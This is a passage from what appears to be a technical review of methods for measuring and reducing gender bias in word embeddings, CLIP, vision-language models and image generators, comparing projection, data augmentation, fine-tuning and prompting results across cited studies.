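One response is to remove more than one direction. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which starts by training a linear classifier to predict gender by comparing a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. INLP then removes the direction the classifier used and trains another classifier on what is left, repeating until such classifiers do little better than chance.

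*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors with a single projection based on the averages of the two groups. The single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed the neighbours of unrelated words less, although INLP produced better WEAT scores.

*LEACE* (2023) provides an exact formula for making the covariance between the embedding and the gender label zero, which for two groups means giving them the same average embedding. The version for data whose labels are known takes each embedding and subtracts the difference between its group's average and the overall average. The standard version needs labels only to fit the formula and can then process unlabelled data.

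According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE achieves "linear guardedness" with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. Linear guardedness means that a linear classifier can do no better, by the usual training losses, than one that ignores the embedding. Gender information can remain, because two groups with the same average can still differ in their spread or shape. The paper points out that some linear scores can then still rank members of one group above members of the other. A non-linear classifier can exploit such differences more fully. Gonen and Goldberg used a non-linear classifier, so even perfect linear erasure would not guarantee passing their test.

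*Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network. The method repeatedly moves each embedding towards the boundary where the network gives both genders the same probability.

### Pruning, prompts and projections in CLIP

Researchers have tried to apply these ideas to CLIP in three main ways. The first treats gender as a property of particular coordinates. CLIP-clip, from 2021, measures how much information each coordinate carries about gender and deletes the most informative ones. SFID, from 2024, instead replaces such coordinates with their average values over images for which a classifier predicted gender with low confidence.

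The second approach works through text. Chuang and colleagues (2023) used pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" to find biased directions, then projected those directions out of the text embeddings. Berg and colleagues (2022) placed a few learned embeddings in front of each text query and trained them adversarially so that a second network could not predict gender from CLIP's similarity scores. Wang and colleagues had used similar training for their object recogniser.

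The third, Subspace Projection Debiasing, applies INLP to CLIP's embeddings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* after finding faults in the coordinate approach. Using FairFace, a collection of face photographs, they identified the 100 coordinates, out of CLIP's 512, that best predicted gender. Of these, 37 were also among the 100 best predictors of race, so replacing them would disturb both attributes. Only 40 of the 100 were also among the top 100 for gender in FACET, a collection of photographs of people in 52 occupations, compared with about 20 expected by chance, so a list of coordinates made from one dataset is a poor guide to another.

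### Can a classifier still find gender in the images?

Zhao and colleagues also ran the closest image equivalent to the classifier test on word vectors. They applied debiasing to CLIP's embeddings of FairFace photographs, trained a new linear classifier on the debiased embeddings, and measured how often it correctly predicted perceived gender.

| Treatment | Gender recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7 |
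| SFID, 100 coordinates replaced | 94.0 |
| One direction removed | 92.9 |
| Five directions removed | 67.7 |
| Ten directions removed | 59.3 |

The objection to hard debiasing clearly holds for coordinate replacement, which left almost all of the gender information in place. Removing five directions worked much better and barely affected predictions of race or age, but a linear classifier still predicted gender with 67.7% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger classifier might recover more.

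Zhao and colleagues conclude that gender is spread over several directions, because removing one barely lowered the classifier's accuracy while removing five lowered it sharply. The experiment shows that removing the direction used by one trained classifier is not enough, but removing a better-chosen direction might be enough. With two gender labels, projecting out the difference between the group averages makes those averages equal, which is all that linear guardedness requires on the data used to fit the projection. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with this simpler projection.

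Their task results suggest that how well gender can be recovered is a poor predictor of CLIP's behavior. They searched Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, with gender-neutral captions and measured how far the top 100 results departed from the collection's gender balance. Projecting out five directions cut this skew from 0.172 to 0.070, while SFID, which leaves gender almost fully recoverable, cut it to 0.074. The average gap between men and women in CLIP's occupation predictions on FACET fell from 11.60 to 9.94 with projection and to 10.15 with SFID. These differences between the two methods are smaller than the reported standard deviations.

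A search compares an image with one text embedding, so it uses only the part of the image embedding that lines up with that text, but a trained classifier can use any part. The remaining gender information should therefore matter most when developers use CLIP's embeddings to train a new system.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested that use, though mainly with cars. In UrbanCars, an existing benchmark, each type of car usually appears with a particular background and a particular object, and a classifier should ignore both. A classifier trained on untreated CLIP embeddings was right 38.7% of the time in the worst group, where both clues were misleading. After treatment with PRISM, a projection method that gets its list of likely biases from a language model, that accuracy fell to 3.2%. Giving PRISM the true biases raised it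 to 17.7%, still below the untreated result.

They attribute the failure to overlap. The directions for background and object had a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one left part of the other, which the classifier could still use. Removing both also damaged information about the cars. Results were mixed on a face dataset where the task is to judge age and another demographic trait gives a misleading clue. With very few counterexamples in training, PRISM raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 78.0% to 83.2%, but a simpler version lowered it to 57.2%. Gender overlaps with age, clothing and setting in photographs, so removing it could plausibly cause similar damage, but the car experiment did not test this.

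### Removing only part of the gender component

Full projection also removes useful information. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that some earlier methods made this worse by projecting out the embeddings of whole prompts. The embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" both encode the occupation, so projecting out their span removes it along with gender. The difference between the two embeddings, which Bolukbasi and colleagues would have used, mostly encodes gender.

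Lian and colleagues use such differences, after averaging several phrasings that a language model writes for each gender. They then shrink the gender component without deleting it. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a gender component of size *a* and a remainder of size *b*. The size of the gender component after treatment is

α = [*E* − *b*√(*E*² − *a*²)] / (*E*² + *b*²), where *E* = *a* + (1 − *b*) / *a*

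For the earlier "nurse" vector, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.8, which gives an α of about 0.24. The new vector is roughly (0.24, 0.97), and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.92, compared with 0.8 after full projection. The formula sets α so that the remaining gender component and the loss of similarity are equal fractions of their maximum values, here about 40% each.

The method is not designed to pass a test of whether gender can be recovered, since a classifier can compensate for a shrunken component by giving it more weight. Its "utility guarantee" limits how far the embeddings can move but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not guarantee accuracy on any task.

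They compared several methods on Flickr30K, using a large version of CLIP. MaxSkew here covers the top 1,000 results and uses the collection's gender balance as the desired share. The figures are averages over queries, multiplied by 100.

| Method | MaxSkew | Correct image in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated CLIP | 20.3 | 91.0 |
| CLIP-clip | 11.7 | 87.7 |
| Adversarially learned prompts (Berg) | 12.9 | 87.2 |
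| SFID | 13.6 | 86.8 |
| Text projection (Chuang) | 14.1 | 84.4 |
| Closed-form method | 11.8 | 90.4 |

A value of 20.3 means that the over-represented gender appears about 22% more often than expected from its share of the collection, and 11.8 means about 13% more often. CLIP-clip reduced skew as much as the closed-form method but lost more accuracy. On a second collection, COCO, where the groups combined gender with skin tone, text projection lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 74.5% without reducing skew.

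Classification improved much less than search. Lian and colleagues also compared how often CLIP correctly identified the occupations of men and women in FACET. The average gap between men and women fell only from 8.9 to 8.3 percentage points, and the largest gap for any occupation fell from 49.8 to 47.5. Balanced search results therefore do not guarantee that CLIP recognises men and women equally well in the same job.

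### Looking for gender units with sparse autoencoders

DebiasLens looks for gender in features that people can inspect. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) attached a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's encoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expands an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. They call each position in the list a neuron, and ideally each neuron represents one recognisable concept.

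Training the autoencoder doesn't require gender labels, but finding the gender neurons does. An and colleagues looked for neurons that were active for nearly everyone of one gender and not for the other. They set the strongest of these to zero, reconstructed the embedding and mixed the result with the original in a ratio of 60 to 40.

They tested a smaller version of CLIP on FairFace. The table gives MaxSkew, again multiplied by 100, for three kinds of query.

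| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated CLIP | 21.9 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| Adversarially learned prompts (Berg) | 11.9 | 29.8 | 28.7 |
| Text projection (Chuang) | 15.4 | 37.4 | 52.0 |
| Bend-VLM | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| DebiasLens, text encoder | 7.1 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| DebiasLens, image encoder | 14.2 | 21.5 | 18.3 |

Text projection increased the skew for occupations and stereotypes, so removing a direction can reduce skew for one set of queries but increase it for another. Bend-VLM, which calculates a new correction for each query, was the most consistent across the three sets.

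An and colleagues tested DebiasLens on the image encoder against a control that switched off randomly chosen neurons. Average gender skew was 18.8 without treatment, 14.1 with random neurons switched off and 13.9 with the supposed gender neurons switched off. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from passing the embedding through the autoencoder, not from removing the gender neurons. The evidence for the age neurons was more convincing, since age skew was 95.8 with random neurons switched off and 83.2 with the age neurons switched off.

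Accuracy also depends heavily on how much of the original embedding the reconstruction replaces. On ImageNette, a test with ten easily distinguished classes, treating the image encoder at the usual setting lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 97.5%, which means about five times as many errors. Replacing the embedding completely lowered accuracy to 59.1%.

### Results on unfamiliar photographs

Several of these methods learn about gender from close-up faces, but people usually search collections of more varied pictures. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on two face collections, UTKFace and FairFace, and on FACET, which shows people in less controlled conditions. Methods that needed labelled images learned from UTKFace. The table gives MaxSkew for gender in the top 1,000 results, not multiplied by 100, and accuracy on ImageNet,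 a general test of image recognition.

| Method | UTKFace | FairFace | FACET | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated CLIP | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.070 | 0.133 | 0.459 | 67.8 |
| Text projection (Chuang) | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1 |
| Joint treatment of text and images | 0.048 | 0.101 | 0.456 | 68.0 |
| Reward gating | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.053 | 70.4 |

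On FACET, the three older methods made almost no difference. For CLIP-clip, this could be because it learns from close-up faces, while FACET contains full scenes. That can't explain the result for text projection, which doesn't learn from face photographs.

The choice of target may explain more, because Han and colleagues aim for equal numbers of men and women, while Lian and colleagues compare results with the mix in the collection. If a collection were three-quarters male, a search that ignored gender would return about three-quarters men, and its skew would be about 0.41 when measured against an even split. A method that perfectly removed gender could therefore still score poorly, and the FACET column may partly reflect who is in the dataset.

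Reward gating avoids this problem because it doesn't try to erase gender. For each query, it compares the best-matching image with a set of gender prompts or example images to decide whether the query is likely to be sensitive to gender. If so, it adjusts the text encoder in ten small steps, rewarding both a close match between text and images and gender balance among the top 1,024 candidates. It then resets the encoder. The test counts the top 1,000 results, so the method optimises almost exactly what the test measures. Its success shows that a search system can balance its output, but doesn't show that gender can be removed from CLIP's image embeddings.

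Reward gating is also slow. Untreated CLIP took 4.5 milliseconds per query, while reward gating took 111 milliseconds for queries it classified as insensitive to gender and 467 for those it classified as sensitive. Most of the rise in ImageNet accuracy came from using a larger CLIP model to calculate the reward. With a reward model of the same size, accuracy was 68.7%, close to the original.

### Treating text and images separately

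Unlike word vectors, CLIP has separate image and text embeddings that must stay compatible. Lian and colleagues found that debiasing only the image embeddings reduced MaxSkew on Flickr30K from 20.3 to 13.4, compared with 13.3 for only the text embeddings and 11.8 for both.

Treating the image embedding as well as the text embedding may help here because the closed-form method shrinks the gender directions without deleting them. If 40% of the gender component remains in one embedding, about 40% of its contribution to the product of the two remains. If 40% remains in both, the contribution falls to about 16%, ignoring the rescaling. If the method deleted those directions from the text embedding entirely, they would contribute nothing to its product with any image, whether or not the image embedding was treated.

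DebiasLens did not benefit in the same way from treating both text and images. For occupation queries on the smaller CLIP model, MaxSkew was 16.2 after treating the text, 21.5 after treating the images and 19.4 after treating both. On a larger model, treating images worked better than treating text, but treating both again gave a result between the two. An and colleagues trained the two autoencoders separately, one on face photographs and the other on captions, so nothing ensured that they would remove matching information.

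### When gender is part of the correct description

Hard debiasing exempts a list of words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", and anyone can check the list. A photograph has no definition to show whether its description should mention gender. Removing gender from every image might stop a model from guessing the gender of someone seen from behind, but it might also stop the model from describing a clearly visible woman as a woman.

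Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed *BioPro* to make this distinction automatically. They took 5,000 pairs of generated pictures from SocialCounterfactuals and, in each pair, subtracted the model's representation of the woman from that of the man. They then projected the main directions of these differences out of the combined representation of image and prompt inside LLaVA, an open VLM. The method leaves an image alone if its component along these directions exceeds a threshold, because that component tended to be larger when gender was clearly visible.

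They tested it on COCO photographs that annotators had labelled as showing a man, a woman or somebody of unclear gender. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained a gendered word.

| Model and method | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untreated | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, projection on every image | 20.3 | 61.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, untreated | 15.9 | 72.6 |
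| LLaVA-NeXT, projection on every image | 11.3 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, BioPro | 12.3 | 64.1 |

Selection preserved some of the gendered words that projection alone would have removed, but BioPro still removed many where gender was clear. In LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the share of captions with gendered words by 13 percentage points where gender was unclear and by nearly 12 where it was clear. Because COCO has about three times as many clear cases as unclear ones, about 620 captions of people whose gender was clear lost their gendered words in the half used for testing, compared with roughly 225 where gender was unclear. In LLaVA-NeXT, the percentage-point drop was also larger for clear cases.

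Calling a visible woman "a person" is less specific but not false, so whether the lost detail is acceptable depends on the use. It would matter more to a blind user who wants a full description than to a company that automatically labels stock photographs. The measure also only counts gendered words and doesn't check whether they are correct, so a caption that calls a woman a man counts as preserving gender.

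The conflict is more obvious in image generators, because a prompt can request a particular gender. Lian and colleagues checked 500 pictures from the five gender-specific prompts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 followed least well, according to an automatic score. Without debiasing, 75.4% showed the requested gender. Text projection lowered this to 53.4%, little better than chance, while the closed-form method kept it at 74.6%.

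Removing gender from a neutral prompt doesn't produce a balanced set of pictures, because the generator still has to give the person some appearance. When Lin and colleagues removed gender by projection alone in FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, the share of pictures showing each occupation's more common gender, averaged over ten stereotyped occupations, fell only from 93.2% to 92.1%. When they added a second term that pushes the prompt's representation towards the under-represented gender, the share fell to 67.8%.

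## Do fixes to data, training and prompts carry over?

Developers can also change a model's training data or prompts instead of its embeddings. The standard method for text is counterfactual data augmentation, which Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*.

### Swapping words and names in text

Lu and colleagues used a dictionary of gendered word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". They copied the training text, used a program to swap the listed words in the copy, and trained the model on both versions. If the original contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen", the copy contains "the man cleaned the kitchen", so neither gender is more closely tied to cleaning.

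According to *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), this narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences in pronoun tasks. It also lengthens training and produces some nonsensical sentences.

Swapping "she" but not "Elizabeth" makes the text inconsistent, so Lu and colleagues left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues pointed out in *It's All in the Name* (2019) that this can strengthen a stereotype. If a passage calls Tom a powerful executive, "he" stays in both the original and the swapped copy, so the model is trained on the same association twice. Replacing names with placeholders doesn't solve this either, because the model still has to process real names in use, as *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes.

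Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead paired 2,500 men's names with 2,500 women's names from US Social Security records, matching them by how common they were and how strongly they indicated gender. They also swapped genders in each document with a probability of one half, rather than duplicating the text, a step that makes almost every word count an even number. The table gives WEAT effect sizes for Word2Vec embeddings trained on news text.

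| Treatment | Art and maths | Arts and sciences | Careers and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.74 |
| Augmentation, gendered words only | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.79 |
| Substitution, words and names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.45 |
| Hard debiasing, two directions removed | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.15 |

The careers test uses first names to represent men and women, which probably explains why swapping only words such as "he" left its result unchanged. Hard debiasing did better than swapping names on that test, but swapping names did more to break up the clusters of stereotyped words that Gonen and Goldberg found. Swapping names made those clusters 49% less pure on average across news and Wikipedia text. The WEAT results were weaker on Wikipedia, where the art and maths score fell only from 1.64 to 1.05.

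Swapping gendered words with a dictionary is not enough for languages with more grammatical gender than English, so *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) swapped the words in the English half of a translation dataset and had an existing model translate the result. The new translations can contain that model's mistakes about gender.

### Balancing photographs

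The simplest image counterpart is resampling, which repeats or drops pictures until each labelled object appears equally often with men and women. The COCO leakage experiments showed that this leaves unlabelled cues in place.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing on a much larger scale in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs, and measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias was a tendency to match ordinary ImageNet pictures more strongly with "man" than with "woman". Association bias was the difference in how strongly the models linked occupations with pictures of men and of women.

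Balancing CLIP's training data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning on balanced data may therefore stop CLIP from favouring "man" in general but leave much of the link between men and particular jobs.

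Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to remove indirect cues. For instance, CLIP might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. Compared with balancing occupations alone, separating gender from such related concepts reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once. Balancing tended to improve image classification and harm retrieval, although better data filtering and a newer model design offset the harm.

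### Replacing the person in the picture

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, made image pairs that are closer to gender-swapped sentences, but used them to test models, not to train them. They took COCO photographs each showing one person, used an image editor to make a male and a female version of that person, and put both versions back into the original scene. They kept only edits whose CLIP embeddings resembled those of real people of the intended gender, which left usable pairs for 3,973 of the 11,541 photographs.

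Smith and colleagues then searched the pictures with gender-neutral captions, using five CLIP-type models. MaxSkew in the top 25 results ranged from 0.23 to 0.29 on the original photographs, but only from 0.22 to 0.24 on the edited pairs. CLIP-clip also lost most of its advantage over untreated CLIP on the edited pairs. They conclude that much of the bias measured on ordinary photographs comes from the scenes rather than the people's gender.

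A separate check supports them. A search program that matched only gender-neutral words between captions scored 0.29 on COCO, about the same as CLIP's 0.28, although it had no information about gender. But the pairs may make every model look more balanced, since a query that matches a scene will tend to retrieve both versions of it. They also hold the background constant but not the person's appearance, and Smith and colleagues warn that the editing tool may overdo pink clothes or beards.

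In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used a similar method for training. They masked the main person in each COCO picture and had an image generator fill the gap 60 times, with 30 different men and 30 different women. They then used filters to choose the version that best matched the caption while preserving the original objects and colours. One training set contained only these filled-in pictures. Another kept the real pictures and added filled-in versions showing a person of the other gender, which is closer to augmentation in text.

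The table gives results for ResNet-50 on real test pictures. Accuracy is mean average precision, a standard score for recognising objects. Leakage here is how much more the model's predictions reveal about gender than the correct labels do. For the last column, the researchers hid the people in the pictures and divided the number of predictions for the more often predicted gender by the number for the other. The ideal ratio is 1.

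| Training method | Accuracy | Leakage | Imbalance in guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 66.4 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Repeating under-represented pictures | 62.6 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Dropping over-represented pictures | 58.3 | 12.2 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training | 63.3 | 3.3 | – |
| Real and filled-in pictures | 66.9 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Filled-in pictures only | 66.0 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Filled-in pictures reduced accuracy far less than resampling did, although adversarial training hid gender better. The filled-in pictures also lowered LIC, the leakage measure for captions, from 2.2 to 0.3 for one captioning model and from 4.7 to 2.5 for BLIP-2.

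The mixture of real and filled-in pictures did less well because it created a new clue to gender. COCO contains more men than women, so most of the added pictures show women, and traces left by the generator become a sign that a picture shows a woman. Hirota and colleagues checked this by regenerating a random body part, such as a hand, in each test picture. This cut the number of men predicted for every woman from 3.2 to 0.6 in a vision transformer trained on the mixture. The ratio barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.0, in one trained only on filled-in pictures.

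This differs from text, where augmentation routinely trains on originals and copies together. A swapped sentence may be odd, but the word "he" is the same whether a person or a program wrote it. The filled-in pictures are also imperfect counterfactuals. Even with the filters, human raters judged the objects held by or near the person to be similar to the original in 57% of cases, compared with 9% without them.

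Generating the whole scene gives more control over who appears in it. Howard and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on generated sets of images that vary race and gender together, then tested it on occupations left out of the training data. MaxSkew fell from 1.02 to 0.77. The improvement partly carried over to real photographs, with MaxSkew falling from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on another collection. But accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 59.3% to 55.4%, and the method passes on to CLIP any bias in how the image generator depicts men and women.

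### Making captions neutral

Another option is to remove gender from the captions and leave the pictures unchanged. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) tried this on LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, three families of models that combine images and text. They trained each model for one more pass through a set of captioned pictures. Using a word list, they changed captions such as "A woman walking her dog" to refer to a person walking their dog, and they raised the chance of using the neutral version from 15% to 100% during the pass. They also ran an extra pass with the original captions, to separate the effect of neutral wording from the effect of longer training.

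To measure intrinsic bias, Cabello and colleagues hid the gendered words in captions and had LXMERT and ALBEF fill the gaps. After the extra training, one version of LXMERT chose a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from about 20%. On Wang and Russakovsky's measure, its object-to-gender amplification on COCO moved from −0.036 to −0.001. Cabello and colleagues treat a value closer to zero as an improvement, but both values are negative, so the extra training brought this model closer to the skew in its data. ALBEF moved from −0.074 to −0.052 with neutral COCO captions and to −0.079 with neutral captions from another collection.

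They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about pictures and to match pictures with captions. For most models, the extra training narrowed the accuracy gaps between men, women and people of unstated gender on both retrieval and VQAv2, a question-answering test. The paper is inconsistent about LXMERT, reporting both that its VQAv2 gap grew slightly and that it shrank by 4.5 points. Overall accuracy usually changed little (BLIP went from 75.3 to 75.2 on VQAv2), but one LXMERT model lost 4.2 points on image retrieval.

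Bias amplification after fine-tuning did not consistently decrease. On GQA, a second question-answering test, it fell in one ALBEF model and rose in BLIP. Amplification before fine-tuning also did not predict amplification afterwards, which is consistent with the weak link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias in language models.

Amplification and accuracy gaps can change independently because they measure different things. Suppose a model wrongly reports a handbag in 10% of pictures of women and a skateboard in 10% of pictures of men. It is equally accurate for both, but its mistakes follow stereotypes. Another model might make more mistakes about women because its training data included fewer of them, without linking women to any particular object. Most of Cabello and colleagues' comparisons rest on a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

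### Prompting, pruning and fine-tuning VLMs

Training on neutral captions changes what a model learns about everyone. Girrbach and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, instead further trained existing VLMs to stop making specific judgements about people. They first measured bias in 22 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters, including the LLaVA and InternVL2 series.

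The researchers gave each model a photograph and a question, such as whether the person was arrogant, could work under pressure or would suit a particular job. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The 5,000 photographs were balanced by gender, and the researchers had removed those that suggested an occupation. Their bias score is the share of traits, skills or occupations for which the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women (*p* < 0.001), so it doesn't measure how large the differences are.

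The models linked "moody" and "arrogant" more with men. They also linked leadership and working under pressure with men, but planning, multitasking and clear communication with women. Their associations for occupations followed the US workforce more closely, linking construction workers and carpenters with men, and nurses and receptionists with women. Some of the most capable models showed the most gender differences, including three InternVL2 models that showed them for over 80% of occupations.

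Girrbach and colleagues tried to reduce bias in five of the models and held back half of the traits, skills and occupations for testing. Prompt engineering added an instruction not to judge people by their appearance. Prompt tuning added 20 learned embeddings to the prompt. Pruning deleted parts of the language model that mattered for bias but not for general performance. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights in the language model's main layers, while LoRA trained small add-on matrices.

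The first three columns give the percentage of items with significant bias. The others give the percentage change in scores on three general tests of image understanding.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME | Seed-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 48 | 56 | – | – | – |
| Prompt engineering | 80 | 40 | 41 | −10.9 | −2.5 | −4.1 |
| Prompt tuning | 14 | 2 | 15 | −59.2 | −57.0 | −22.4 |
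| Pruning 10% | 54 | 40 | 33 | −35.4 | −16.9 | −19.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38 | 18 | 29 | −24.0 | −17.1 | −14.0 |
| LoRA | 56 | 22 | 38 | −9.6 | −13.6 | −4.8 |

Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, using LoRA when general ability matters more. On a fourth test, MMMU, full fine-tuning even raised the average score from 0.26 to 0.31. But results varied widely between models. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the measured bias about skills and occupations in InternVL2-8B, yet increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had the least bias before fine-tuning.

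The training pushed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" towards 50% each. But a photograph can't show whether someone is arrogant, so the right answer would be "unsure". A model that is equally undecided about everyone gets a low score because it has no gender gap, but it has not learned to decline the question. Learning to be undecided on multiple-choice questions could also explain some of the drop in performance on general tests.

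In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found even greater damage when they applied several existing remedies to other VLMs. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture, a method based on counterfactual prompts reduced InstructBLIP's accuracy from 81.5% to 50%, no better than guessing. Some of these failures came from answers in the wrong format. Their own method, which needs no training and gives visual information more influence on the text, changed accuracy by less than two points in all three models they tested.

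### Examples placed in the prompt

A prompt can also include worked examples, such as pictures with good captions, before the picture the model has to describe. This method, called in-context learning, changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested how the gender of the people in the examples affects six open VLMs.

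The models first ran without examples. The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women. An error is the wrong gender for captions and pronouns, and a wrong answer for questions.

| Task and dataset | Qwen-VL | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Idefics3 | Phi-3.5 | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
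| Pronouns, one person (VisoGender) | −2.90 | −27.54 | −1.45 | 13.04 | −4.35 | 2.90 |
| Pronouns, two people (VisoGender) | −8.89 | −45.36 | −8.10 | 35.91 | −3.36 | 3.64 |
| Captions (COCO) | −0.94 | −0.09 | −1.69 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Captions (DCI) | 0.84 | 0.84 | −1.68 | 0.00 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Questions (VisualCoT) | – | −0.31 | – | 6.42 | – | 1.61 |

For three models, the gender gap reverses between the two caption datasets, and Xiang and colleagues warn against judging a model from one dataset. The warning is sound, but these reversals are weak evidence for it. DCI has only 119 test pictures of each gender, so a gap of 0.84 points is a difference of one picture. The differences between tasks are much more convincing. Phi-3.5 had almost no gap in captions but made far more pronoun errors about men, while MiniCPM made far more about women.

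Xiang and colleagues then added two, four, six or eight examples showing only men, only women, or equal numbers of both. Examples of one gender mainly increased errors about the other. With eight examples of women, MiniCPM's gap on single-person pronouns went from −27.5 to 27.2. On the two-person task, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight examples of men, compared with 9.7% after eight of women.

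The effect on captions was smaller and less consistent. For Phi-3.5 on COCO, the gap was −1.88 with eight examples of men and 2.14 with eight of women. With balanced examples the gap was −0.75, better than with the male-only set but worse than with no examples. Developers still have a reason to use examples, because they nearly doubled the score for similarity to human captions, from 18.9 to about 36. Quality scores like this one hardly changed with the gender of the examples, so developers could not detect the shift from them.

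Choosing examples that resemble the new picture did not help either. The COCO pool had about twice as many men as women, and the most similar examples were mostly of men. Balancing the pool removed only part of the resulting bias.

In visual question answering, the gender of the examples made almost no difference to the gap between men and women, which varied by at most 1.82 points across the sets of examples. Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples affect gender bias only when the answer contains gendered words, though they could test only three models on this task.

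This pattern suggests that the models may partly be copying the examples. In the pronoun task, eight examples of men are also eight examples of "his", so a model can repeat that word without relying on a stereotype about any occupation.

To test whether the pictures contribute to the gap, Xiang and colleagues replaced the example photographs with images generated from the same captions. The models then mentioned gender less often, so the researchers compared only captions that did mention it. The gap shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons across four models and grew in six. The largest drop was from 2.53 to 1.63 points, in Phi-3.5 with eight examples of women, but nearly all the others were under half a point. Using synthetic images is therefore an easy fix with a small effect, and it matters much less than the gender of the people shown.

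Text-only language models also tend to repeat answers that appear often or last in the examples they are given. Researchers have also used this sensitivity to reduce gender bias in language models, and Zhao and colleagues list prompting with examples among the existing methods. Xiang and colleagues did not run a text-only version of their tests, so their results can't show whether adding pictures makes a model more or less likely to follow the gender of its examples.

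## In a model that reads text and images, which side does the bias come from?

A model that combines pictures with text can learn a stereotype from the pictures, the text, or the way they occur together. Developers want to know which, so that they know what to repair. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021) made an early attempt to separate these sources in *Worst of Both Worlds*. They studied VL-BERT, which extends the approach of the text model BERT to pictures with captions.

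They hid the name of an object in a caption such as "the man is drinking beer" and recorded the probability that the model gave to the hidden word. Their association score compares this probability with the one from a neutral input:

*S*(object, gender) = ln [*P*(object | gendered input) / *P*(object | neutral input)]

The bias for an object is its score for women minus its score for men. Suppose "purse" has a probability of 0.30 after "the woman is carrying a", 0.02 after "the man is carrying a" and 0.10 after the neutral input, "the person is carrying a". Dividing each gendered probability by the neutral one and taking the natural log gives scores of ln 3 = 1.10 for women and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for men, so the bias is 2.71 towards women. Srinivasan and Bisk changed the neutral input to measure different sources of bias.

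| Source of bias | Gendered input | Neutral input |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pictures with captions | VL-BERT with "the man" and no picture | BERT with the same sentence |
| The caption | VL-BERT with a picture and "the man" | The same picture with "the person" |
| The picture | VL-BERT with pictures of men and "the person" | The same sentence with no picture |

They tested purses, briefcases, aprons, suits, wine and beer, using six pictures of men and six of women for each object. Training on captioned pictures shifted the model's associations for these objects towards men. For example, "purse" became more likely after "the man" and less likely after "the woman". Purses and aprons were also more likely when the picture showed a woman, and briefcases and beer when it showed a man. The gender word in the caption affected the same four objects, but neither the picture nor the gender word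 made much difference for suits or wine.

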